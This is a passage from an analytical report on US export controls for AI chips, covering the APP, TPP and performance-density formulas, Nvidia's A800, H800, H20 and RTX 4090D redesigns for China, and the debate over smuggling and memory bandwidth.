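The formula's designers foresaw that manufacturers would attach specialised chips to ordinary processors. The Bureau's guide includes a hypothetical server with one four-core processor and one coprocessor containing 64 small floating-point engines. The server rates 0.0864 WT, nearly 90% of it from the coprocessor. In 2012 the Bureau also clarified that exporters must add up the performance of processors and accelerators on the same piece of silicon, including graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that later came to dominate AI.

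But the coprocessor in the example worked at 64 bits. AI developers mostly use operations of 16 bits or fewer, which APP does not count. A chip that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is.

Nvidia moved its designs towards shorter numbers, adding 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers, in 2017. Each of the first Tensor Cores could do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle on 16-bit inputs, but none of these operations counted towards APP.

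In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured how peak speed grew across chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while peak 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the group of chips. Over a decade, those rates would multiply 16-bit speed by about 127 and 64-bit speed by about 6 to 29. They conclude that 64-bit units became a lower priority for Nvidia.

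Nvidia's B300, introduced in 2025, has a 64-bit peak of only about 1.3 teraflops. AMD's MI355X, from the same year, is about as fast as the B300 at 16 bits but kept far more of the 64-bit capacity that scientific users need. The table uses approximate peak speeds and the weight for non-vector processors, which the guide also used for its coprocessor.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (teraflops) | 64-bit peak (teraflops) | APP (WT) |
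|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 67 | 20 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 | 79 | 24 |

By adjusted peak performance, AMD's MI355X is about 60 times as powerful as Nvidia's B300, although the two are about equally fast at the arithmetic AI developers use most. The older H200 rates about 50 times as high as the B300 despite having less than half the B300's 16-bit speed. If the chips counted as vector processors, the B300 would still rate only about 1.2 WT, while the MI355X would reach about 71 WT.

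The B300's rating of 0.39 WT is about half the limit that Wassenaar's members chose in 2005, so the chip would fall below the limit even if they had never raised it. A server with eight B300s and two of AMD's EPYC 9965 processors would rate about 14 WT even if the exporter had to count all ten chips together, and more than three quarters of that would come from the two ordinary processors.

Lowering the limit would not have helped. AMD's EPYC 9015, the lowest-rated processor in the same series as the 9965, has an APP of 0.392 WT. Any APP limit low enough to cover a B300 would therefore cover practically every server built with that series, including machines that run websites and company databases.

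CTP would have caught both the B300 and the MI355X. It gave half credit for 16-bit operations, so both chips would have had enormous ratings. Officials had good reason to drop short operations in 2006, because counting them made cheap processors look more like supercomputers than they were. AI later made those operations valuable, and the Bureau had to write separate rules for the chips that performed them.

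## The October 2022 rule and the A800 and H800 chips

The first American limit on AI chips began with two private letters. In late August 2022, Nvidia and its competitor AMD said that the Commerce Department had placed their most advanced chips under export control (Euronews, 2022). In a securities filing of 31 August, Nvidia named its A100 and H100 and said it would also need a licence for any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a similar general rule, and its limit for chips took effect on 21 October.

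### The two-part test

The new entry on the control list, 3A090, covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions, which the Federal Register sets out:

- Its interconnect bandwidth was 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic with its working memory.
- Its processing power was 4,800 or more.

Processing power here means trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by bit length. The name total processing performance (TPP) came a year later.

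As with MTOPS, an exporter used peak speeds and reported whichever operation gave the highest score. The extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data did not count. In the Bureau's example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both come to 4,800.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip since 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones:

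312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

The two results are equal because the score is proportional to bit length, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves it unchanged. The A100 was 4% above the limit for processing power. It was also just above the limit for interconnect bandwidth, because its direct links to other GPUs carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second and its connection to the host server, which also counts, adds about 64. The two limits look like the A100's specifications rounded down.

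By adjusted peak performance (APP), the A100 rated only about 6 weighted teraflops, far below the computer limit of 29.

The technical notes were less clear than the example. They defined the bit length of an operation as the highest bit length of any input or output. Nvidia's Tensor Cores multiply 16-bit numbers but can add up the products at 32 bits, so on a literal reading the A100 scored 312 × 32, or 9,984. The Bureau's example suggests that it intended 312 × 16, or 4,992. Companies complained that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. A year later, the Bureau agreed in the Federal Register that the calculation was ambiguous. The A100 exceeded the limit on either reading, but the ambiguity could determine whether a weaker chip did.

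A computer was controlled if it contained even one controlled chip. The rule also restricted chips and other items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, whether or not the chips were above the limit. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Unlike APP, this total included processors joined by InfiniBand or Ethernet if they were in the same place. To apply the supercomputer limit, an exporter had to find out what a customer was building.

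### Why interconnect bandwidth was in the test

The Bureau presented the rule as narrow. At a public briefing on 13 October, Thea D. Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said that the limits applied only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers in existence (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). She described the controlled chips as very fast and "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". The Bureau wanted to disturb commercial trade as little as possible, and adding the second condition, on communication between chips, meant that fewer chips would need a licence.

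CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains the choice more fully. Large AI models run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so chips for data centres have fast links. A video game console also needs a powerful parallel processor, but that processor works alone. By limiting the rule to chips with fast links, the government could restrict data-centre chips and still allow sales of console chips.

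The October 2022 rule did not cover Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale the same month, because the card has no direct links to other GPUs. The RTX 4090 reaches about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of about 5,300. That would have put it in the same class as the A100 if the rule had considered only processing power.

The drawback was that a chip escaped control if it failed to meet just one condition. A manufacturer could choose which one, and would naturally give up the capability its customers would miss least.

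### A limit meant to fall behind

The administration did not intend to raise the threshold as chips improved. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser explained the policy in a speech on technology (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said American controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

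Sullivan did not mention a performance threshold, but Kendler cited his speech at her briefing and said the new rule was meant to carry out the approach he described. A fixed limit serves that purpose without further decisions, because the fastest chips keep improving while the best chip that China can buy freely stays the same. At the rate Nvidia's 16-bit arithmetic has sped up, the fastest chips become about eleven times as fast in five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues later put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at a factor of 23.6.

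This reversed the logic of the MTOPS years, when officials treated a limit that had fallen behind the market as a mistake to correct, because it caught ordinary computers and buyers could get equivalent machines anyway. Under Sullivan's policy, the limit was meant to fall behind. The old objections still applied, and the 2022 rule only partly addressed them. Its interconnect condition kept ordinary products out of the controls for the time being. In 2023 the Bureau also conceded in the Federal Register that its figures might need re-evaluating over time.

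The government relied on other parts of the same rule to keep China from getting equivalent chips elsewhere. These provisions restricted the equipment China needed to make advanced chips and extended American licensing to foreign-made chips produced with American technology or tools. A fixed limit could not work without them, because it would lose its effect once Chinese companies could supply large numbers of chips above it. In 2022 that seemed unlikely to happen soon. CSIS cites an estimate by the investment firm Fubon that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China. However, some Chinese designers had chips that were not far below the limit.

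The rule also dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers that the 1996 tiers had relied on. Above the limit, most applications to export chips to China faced a presumption of denial, whoever the customer was. The Bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, made it harder to identify purely civilian sales. CSIS cites a case in which the narrower approach failed. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology, but the university bought them through shell companies and went on building leading supercomputers with the latest Xeons.

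### How Nvidia made the A800 and H800

Nvidia had a strong reason to keep selling to China, which accounted for 26% of its revenue in its 2022 financial year, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022). In late September, before the rule came out, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that Nvidia was considering alternatives that would meet most Chinese customers' needs.

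The first was the A800, which became public in early November. Nvidia said that production had begun in the third quarter. If it meant its financial quarter, which ended later than the calendar quarter, on 30 October, production still started no more than about three weeks after the rule. Nvidia could move this fast because it already knew from the August letter which two properties mattered, and it did not need a new design.

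CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains how Nvidia slowed the A100's links without reducing its processing power. Large chips often come out of the factory with small defects, so Nvidia builds in spare circuits and fuses, which are tiny connections that can be blown to switch off faulty parts permanently. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to reduce the speed of their links.

It mattered that the links were slowed permanently, because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the controlled bandwidth. If Nvidia had slowed them with software, a customer might have reversed the change, and the chip would still have needed a licence.

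eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reported that a specification posted by Omnisky, a Chinese distributor, listed the A800's total link bandwidth as 400 gigabytes per second. The A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes per second each, so the reduction is equivalent to removing four of them. In March 2023, Nvidia modified the newer H100 in the same way and called the result the H800.

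The table gives approximate peak speeds for the versions used in large servers. The link speeds leave out the connection to the host server.

| Chip | Announced or first reported | 16-bit peak (teraflops) | Processing power under the 2022 rule | Links to other GPUs (gigabytes per second) | 64-bit peak (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 19.5 |
| A800 | November 2022 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 19.5 |
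| H100 | March 2022 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 67 |
| H800 | March 2023 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 1 |

The H800's processing power was more than three times the rule's threshold, but Nvidia could sell it to almost any company in China without a licence.

Nvidia could also have complied by reducing processing power. A 4% cut would have brought the A100 below 4,800 without slowing its links, but the H100 would have needed a 70% cut. The interconnect condition therefore had little effect on the version of the A100 that China could buy, but a large effect on the version of the H100.

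The H800 also lost nearly all its 64-bit speed. Nvidia had no reason to cut this for the chip test, because the 16-bit score was higher anyway, but it may have done so because of the supercomputer definition. About 1,500 H100s reach that definition's 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops. Because the H800 has so little 64-bit speed, the 32-bit limit of 200 petaflops applies first, and reaching it takes about 3,000 H800s. The cut roughly doubled the size of the system that a Chinese customer could build in one place before the supercomputer rule applied, though whether Nvidia intended this is a guess.

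### Compliance or loophole

An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. According to Euronews, the company would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the chips as legal products that Nvidia designed around the interconnect condition. Rhodium Group's *All In* reports that Intel also released a reduced version of an AI processor for China within months.

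Critics mostly faulted the rule. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the Bureau had relied too much on the specifications of individual chips and that interconnect speed had proved too easy to game. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) goes further and says that the H800 matched the H100's performance. The two chips did have the same peak speed for AI, but the H800's links to other chips were slower.

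In October 2023, the Bureau announced that it was dropping the interconnect condition because it had learned that uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

Critics also complained that the Commerce Department took too long to revise the rule. RAND says that Commerce recognised its mistake within a month of the rule, while former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. On either account, officials knew before the H800 appeared in March 2023. IFP's *The H20 Problem* calculates that the H800 was then on the market for nearly seven months. Rhodium Group, however, considered the revision agile for a regulator. Commerce had spent part of the year reviewing public comments and consulting its technical advisers, but it could have stopped sales of a particular chip by letter, as it had in August 2022.

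### What the slower links cost

Slower links lengthen a training run more when chips spend more of it waiting for data. Suppose that an H100 spends 10% of a run doing nothing but exchanging data with the other GPUs in its server. Cutting the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second makes those exchanges take 2.25 times as long, so the run takes 12.5% longer. If the exchanges take up half of the run, it takes 62.5% longer. Programmers can reduce the delay to almost nothing if they have the chip calculate while the data is moving. The cut was therefore a handicap, but customers could reduce it with better software or more chips.

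The best-known case is V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company says in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously.

V3 placed heavy demands on the links between chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. This greatly reduces the amount of calculation, but the experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly pass data to one another. DeepSeek reports that moving data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations.

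Its engineers dealt with this partly by scheduling work so that each chip could calculate on one batch of data while it sent and received another. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for managing the traffic and limited each piece of text to experts on at most four servers. They also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single calculations across several chips and needs very fast links.

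Some of this effort had little to do with the export version of the chip. Nvidia had slowed the links between the eight GPUs inside each server, which DeepSeek says run at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice. The network between servers was even slower, at 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, and a company using H100s on the same network would have faced the same bottleneck. The 20 reserved blocks, about 15% of each chip, therefore don't measure how much the rule hindered DeepSeek. A matching run on H100s would provide a comparison, but nobody has published one.

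V3 shows that slower links did not stop a capable company from training a strong model. It is much weaker evidence on whether a limit on processing power would have worked, because the H800 was as fast as the H100 at AI processing. RAND argues that if the Commerce Department had corrected the rule sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, a later chip for China with about 6.7 times less computing power than the H100. If processing power were the only constraint, the same run would have taken more than a year on 2,048 H20s, or DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in 57 days.

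Even that comparison covers only the final run. Allen told a U.S. House committee in *Written Testimony* that DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of about $5 million left out the hundreds of experiments before that run. Those experiments also needed chips, and slower chips would have meant fewer experiments or a longer wait for results.

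## The October 2023 rule: total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS announced a new version of 3A090, under which a chip could no longer avoid the controls by having slower links to other chips. The rule took effect on 17 November, but the government applied it to Nvidia's data-centre chips from 23 October. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the 2022 rule, then needed an export licence.

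The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) summarises the new entry as restricting chips that exceed either the old figure for processing power or a new figure for density. This is nearly right, but density matters only for chips above a minimum level of processing power.

In reply to a comment about transfer rates, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it was keeping that parameter in 3A090, but the entry contains no such condition. A transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second remains only in 3A991, which covers less sensitive electronics.

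Once BIS dropped the interconnect condition, manufacturers could no longer choose which capability to give up. BIS was still interested in links between chips, and it asked the public for designs that would let a set of up to 256 AI chips communicate freely with each other but send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the set. By comparison, the network on which DeepSeek trained V3 gave each GPU 50 gigabytes per second. Each chip in the set might hold a secret key in tamper-proof circuitry to prove that it belonged there. The set could train small and medium models but would be nearly useless as part of a huge cluster, so BIS might exempt it from the controls.

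### Total processing performance

The new rule gave the measure of processing power a name and a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, D = A × B + C, and AI models spend most of their computing time on this operation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore usually calculate total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet by the bit length.

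The technical notes settle the ambiguities of the 2022 rule and keep some of its conventions:

- The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. The length of the result doesn't matter, so the A100 scores 4,992 and not 9,984.
- The exporter still uses the format with the highest score and counts only dense operations, those done without skipping zeros. Nvidia's data sheets often print the speeds with skipping, which are twice as high.
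- The exporter adds up all the processing units on the integrated circuit.
- The exporter must assume the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manuals or brochures, as under the old MTOPS formula.

A package, the sealed unit that a customer buys, can hold several pieces of silicon called dies. The rule refers to an integrated circuit rather than a package, but the control list counts multichip circuits as integrated circuits, and the definition of density refers to dies in the plural. A manufacturer therefore can't halve a chip's TPP by building it from two dies in one package.

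Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

The 8-bit format gives practically the same result. The exporter ignores the H100's 64-bit score, which is only about 4,300. The chip's TPP is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800 that BIS carried over from 2022.

The factor of 2 is easy to misplace. In calculating the TPP of the RTX 4090 gaming card, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a University of California, Berkeley critique of the controls, mislabels the card's data-sheet speed of 330.3 trillion operations per second as MacTOPS. That would give a TPP of 10,570, but the paper also leaves out the 2, so the two errors cancel out and the result is the correct figure of about 5,285.

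The choice of format matters more for newer chips. Nvidia's B300 scores about 40,000 at 16 bits but about 56,000 at 4 bits, because Nvidia gave it disproportionately fast 4-bit arithmetic. The exporter has to use the higher figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues evidently used it too when they put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at a factor of 23.6. At 16 bits, the factor would be about 17.

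### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Makers of advanced processors have used them since the 2010s. The area excludes memory dies and logic dies made with older, flat transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower a package's density by adding a large, cheap die of the older kind.

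The H100 has one such die, of 814 square millimetres:

15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4

BIS added density to stop buyers from avoiding the TPP limit by using a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. Suppose a manufacturer could divide the H100's design into eight equal chips and sell them separately. Each would have a TPP of 1,978, far below 4,800, and eight of them would have the same combined peak performance as the original. But each would also have an eighth of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, the same as the H100's, and a density limit would cover it.

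Performance density matters only for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. If the manufacturer divided the H100 into ten smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall below the threshold. The buyer would have to connect ten chips to replace one, and the links between them would be slower than the circuits within a single chip. If the manufacturer connected the ten chips and sold them in one package, the exporter would have to add up their TPP, for a total of 15,824.

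A real example is Nvidia's L4, a small card for running trained AI models. Its TPP is only about 1,940, an eighth of the H100's. But its die measures only about 294 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.6, which puts it in the same class as the H100 under the rule.

The strictest density limit is 5.92, which is the density of a chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and an area of about 811 square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres and has a density of 6.04, just above the limit. BIS may well have derived the limit from a large chip of the A100's class, so that smaller chips of equal quality would also need a licence, but this is a guess.

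### The limits as a procedure

The October 2023 entry has two tiers. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker ones that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. All of the figures for these limits are in the Federal Register text of October 2023, though later papers often attribute them to the rules of January 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for example, compare the 2022 controls with "the 2025 regulation".

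An exporter can classify a chip by answering these questions in order and stopping at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Is its TPP 4,800 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.a.
2. Is it designed or marketed for data centres? If not, 3A090 doesn't apply.
3. Is its TPP below 1,600? If so, 3A090 doesn't apply.
4. Is its density 5.92 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.a.
5. Is its density 3.2 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.b.
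6. Is its TPP 2,400 or more and its density 1.6 or more? If so, it is in 3A090.b. If not, 3A090 doesn't apply.

A chip outside 3A090 may still need a licence under another entry or because of who is buying it.

Above a TPP of 1,600, the density limits let manufacturers freely sell only data-centre chips that use their silicon inefficiently. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays free of the controls only if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest die that chipmakers can print. Between 2,400 and 4,800, the density must be below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres and therefore at least two dies.

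A factory making chips for another company may not know enough about the design to calculate TPP, so BIS gave factories a cruder test. If a customer headquartered in China orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory should presume that the finished product needs a licence until it learns otherwise.

BIS also extended the controls on these chips from China and Macau to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from close partners of the United States. Applications for China and the other D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial, and most others a presumption of approval. Companies with a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country needed a licence wherever they took delivery, because BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres abroad.

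### Gaming chips and the notification procedure

Once BIS dropped the interconnect condition, it needed another way to keep gaming chips out of the controls, or every fast graphics card would have required a licence. The second question in the procedure therefore exempts a chip with a total processing performance below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. BIS explained that it did not want the lower limits to catch more and more consumer chips as those chips improved.

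This exemption brought back a kind of rule that computer controls had mostly avoided, because it depends on whether a chip is "marketed for use in datacenters." Anyone with the data can check a chip's TPP and performance density, but marketing is the maker's own description of the chip. BIS seems to have known that the criterion was imprecise, since it asked for comments on how to define it better.

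Gupta and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips would hold. Nvidia lets its data-centre GPUs exchange data directly but blocks this on the RTX 4090 through the driver, the software that runs the card, rather than in the silicon. In June 2024 a startup called Tiny Corp released a modified driver that removed the block. Gupta and colleagues also cite reports of RTX 3090 and 4090 cards doing AI work in China. The cards still lack the fast dedicated links and large memories of data-centre chips, so they are poor substitutes for those chips when training the biggest models. For smaller jobs, the distinction depends largely on how Nvidia labels the cards.

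The rule created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for data-centre chips in 3A090.b and consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090. For China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS through its online system before the first shipment. BIS and the other agencies have 25 days to review the notice. If none of them objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number for its customs filing and can ship. Otherwise, it has to apply for a licence. Exports to most other countries in groups D:1 and D:4 don't require notice. The exception doesn't cover sales to military users.

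The procedure closely resembles the one Congress created in 1997 for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, but allows 25 days instead of ten. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, each taking the exporter about 19 minutes, but only about 200 additional licence applications. It evidently thought most of the new paperwork would be for chips it might be willing to let companies export.

### Four chips just under the limits

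In early November 2023, before the rule took general effect, reports described three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. At the end of December, Nvidia added the RTX 4090D, a gaming card. The table uses dense 8-bit speeds and approximate die areas.

| Chip | 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Nearest limit | Distance below it |
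|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | 588.5 | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 | 1.9% |

The H20 is a data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, so the result depends on its performance density, which is 2.9, below both the 5.92 and 3.2 thresholds. It would meet the test in the sixth question if its TPP were 2,400, but its TPP is 2,368.

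Nvidia kept the H20 under the density limit by using the H100's large die and disabling most of its computing capacity. A die with only the circuits that the H20 uses would have had a density of at least 3.2 if it were smaller than 740 square millimetres, which would have put the chip in 3A090.b. The limit therefore made the H20 more expensive to produce than its speed required. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, though much of that difference comes from the B300's newer design.

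The L20 narrowly fails the fifth question, with a density of 3.14, and the sixth doesn't cover it either because its TPP is below 2,400. The L2 uses the same die as the L4 but runs at about four fifths of the L4's speed. Its density of 5.2 would put it in 3A090.b, but its TPP is below 1,600, so the exporter never reaches the density questions.

The RTX 4090D relies on the exemption for consumer chips. Nvidia made it by cutting the RTX 4090's TPP by 11%, from 5,285 to 4,708, but the new card's performance density is still far above 5.92. If Nvidia had marketed the same card for data centres, it would have fallen under 3A090.a, and an application to sell it to China would have faced a presumption of denial.

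None of the three data-centre chips falls under 3A090.b. Nvidia could have offered China a chip in that category with up to twice the H20's processing power, provided BIS raised no objection within 25 days. It apparently preferred a weaker chip that it could sell without asking. A company planning to sell a product for several years would have had good reason to make that choice, because the agencies could object to any new purchase order.

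### Raimondo's warning

Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, responded to the redesigns on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except the most powerful ones, because most AI chips would have commercial uses.

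The two statements are hard to reconcile. Companies use a published limit to know what they may sell, and Nvidia's new chips complied with the limit that Raimondo's department had issued seven weeks before. Her warning implied that the real limit was lower and that companies would learn what it was only after designing a product. Her department could have acted on the warning by letter, as it had in August 2022. If a government often used such letters, it would have less need for a formula, but exporters would lose the predictability a formula gives them.

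Commerce did not carry out the threat. It let Nvidia launch the RTX 4090D less than a month later and did not control the H20 until April 2025, after Raimondo had left office.

### The dispute over redesign

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues argue that controls based on performance thresholds are futile because each time the government restricts one chip, another appears just below the limit. They consider these weaker chips good enough because better software makes up for slower hardware.

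Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It performed about as well as the best openly available models of the time on several tests, and Tencent says in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s. The researchers also examined the training code for signs of which hardware Tencent had used. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported since 2020, and a form of direct data exchange that Nvidia reserves for data-centre GPUs.

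These clues rule out gaming cards and older chips, but they can't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's own statement. There is no particular reason to doubt that statement, since Tencent openly named the A100, a controlled chip, in the documentation for another model.

The argument is weak where it infers from one successful model that export controls are futile. Gupta and colleagues say the H20 has three quarters of the H100's performance, a figure they take from a news report, but its TPP is 15% of the H100's.

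A rough calculation shows what this meant for Tencent. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 trillion trillion operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 10,000 H20s would need about six weeks, as would about 1,500 H100s. The H20 made the model more expensive to train, but Tencent, one of China's largest companies, could easily afford it.

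The software argument has a similar gap, because American companies also use all the techniques that Gupta and colleagues list. These include training with shorter numbers (which can be up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100), splitting a model across many GPUs, and mixture-of-experts designs. If a technique doubles what both an H20 and an H100 can do, the ratio between them stays the same.

Whether that answers the objection depends on the limit's purpose. If the government wants to keep China from reaching a fixed level of AI capability, *Whack-a-Chip* makes a strong argument, because efficiency gains defeat that aim by steadily reducing the number of chips needed. The 1995 Stanford study had made the same point about military programs of fixed size. But Sullivan had set a relative aim, the largest possible lead. The paper's argument is weak against that aim because software that everyone can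 use does not shrink a lead in hardware.

A more favourable view of the revision had emerged by 2025. On this view, the new limits caught the chips that mattered, and Chinese buyers who wanted them had to turn from legal redesigns to smuggling. That would be some progress, because a government can prosecute smugglers but not companies that comply with a badly written rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on building verification devices into AI chips, take the compatible position that thresholds in general are always imperfect but still feasible, and that governments should monitor and renegotiate them.

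The first half of the favourable judgement holds up well. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had the H100's full processing power. Under the 2023 rule, the best chip it could sell freely was the H20, which had less than half the TPP of the A100 from 2020. Later redesigns had to stay below the TPP limit, and none got around it the way the H800 had got around the interconnect condition. The H20 did have an advantage in memory, which TPP does not measure, and this became the next point of dispute.

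Redesign continued alongside smuggling. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that Nvidia was on course to deliver more than a million H20s to China, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter ending in April 2025. In January 2025 it also released a successor to its gaming card for China, the RTX 5090D, whose advertised speed gives a TPP of 4,750, about 1% below the same limit of 4,800.

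Smuggling was substantial too. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in the eight months to May 2025.

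Counting chips understates what smuggling contributed. If the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips were all of the H100's class, they had the processing power of about 940,000 H20s, close to the total Nvidia was expected to deliver legally. The low estimate of 10,000 chips would match only 67,000 H20s. The range is too wide to tell whether smuggling or legal sales gave China more computing power.

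Some of the evidence in *Whack-a-Chip* fits this picture. Besides the A100s at Tencent, it cites a research team that used eight H100s for a video game model in 2024. The A100s could have been bought legally before the controls, and either group could have rented its chips abroad. The paper infers that Tencent owned its chips from code that adjusts network settings cloud companies rarely let customers change, but this doesn't establish how or when Tencent got them.

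Gupta and colleagues also expected Chinese chips to catch up with American ones eventually, which would make any limit on exports pointless. By 2026 China had caught up more in the quality of its chips than in the quantity it could make. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, only slightly weaker than Nvidia's H200, and so several times as powerful as the H20. But they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027. They doubt that a gap created by export controls can last, and point to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from foreign rivals during the Industrial Revolution. If the production estimates are right, China will still be short of advanced chips some years after it stops being short of advanced designs.

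## Memory bandwidth and the H20 and H200 decisions

The October 2023 limits made Nvidia cut the H20's processing power, but they did not restrict its memory. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and it has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. TPP does not include either figure, and the H100's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. The H20 is still faster than the H100 at generating text for a single user.

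### The time to generate one token

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read practically all of the model's parameters from memory, and it performs about two operations with each. (A mixture-of-experts model needs only some of its parameters for each token.)

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits, or one byte, each. They fill 70 gigabytes, so an H20 needs this long to read them once:

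70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds

The arithmetic requires 140 billion operations, which take less than 0.0005 seconds at the H20's peak of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The chip can calculate while it reads, so the total time is the longer of the reading and calculating times, and the H20's arithmetic units are idle for about 97% of it.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Reading time (milliseconds) | Arithmetic time (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
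|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 17.5 | 0.47 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 20.9 | 0.07 | 48 |
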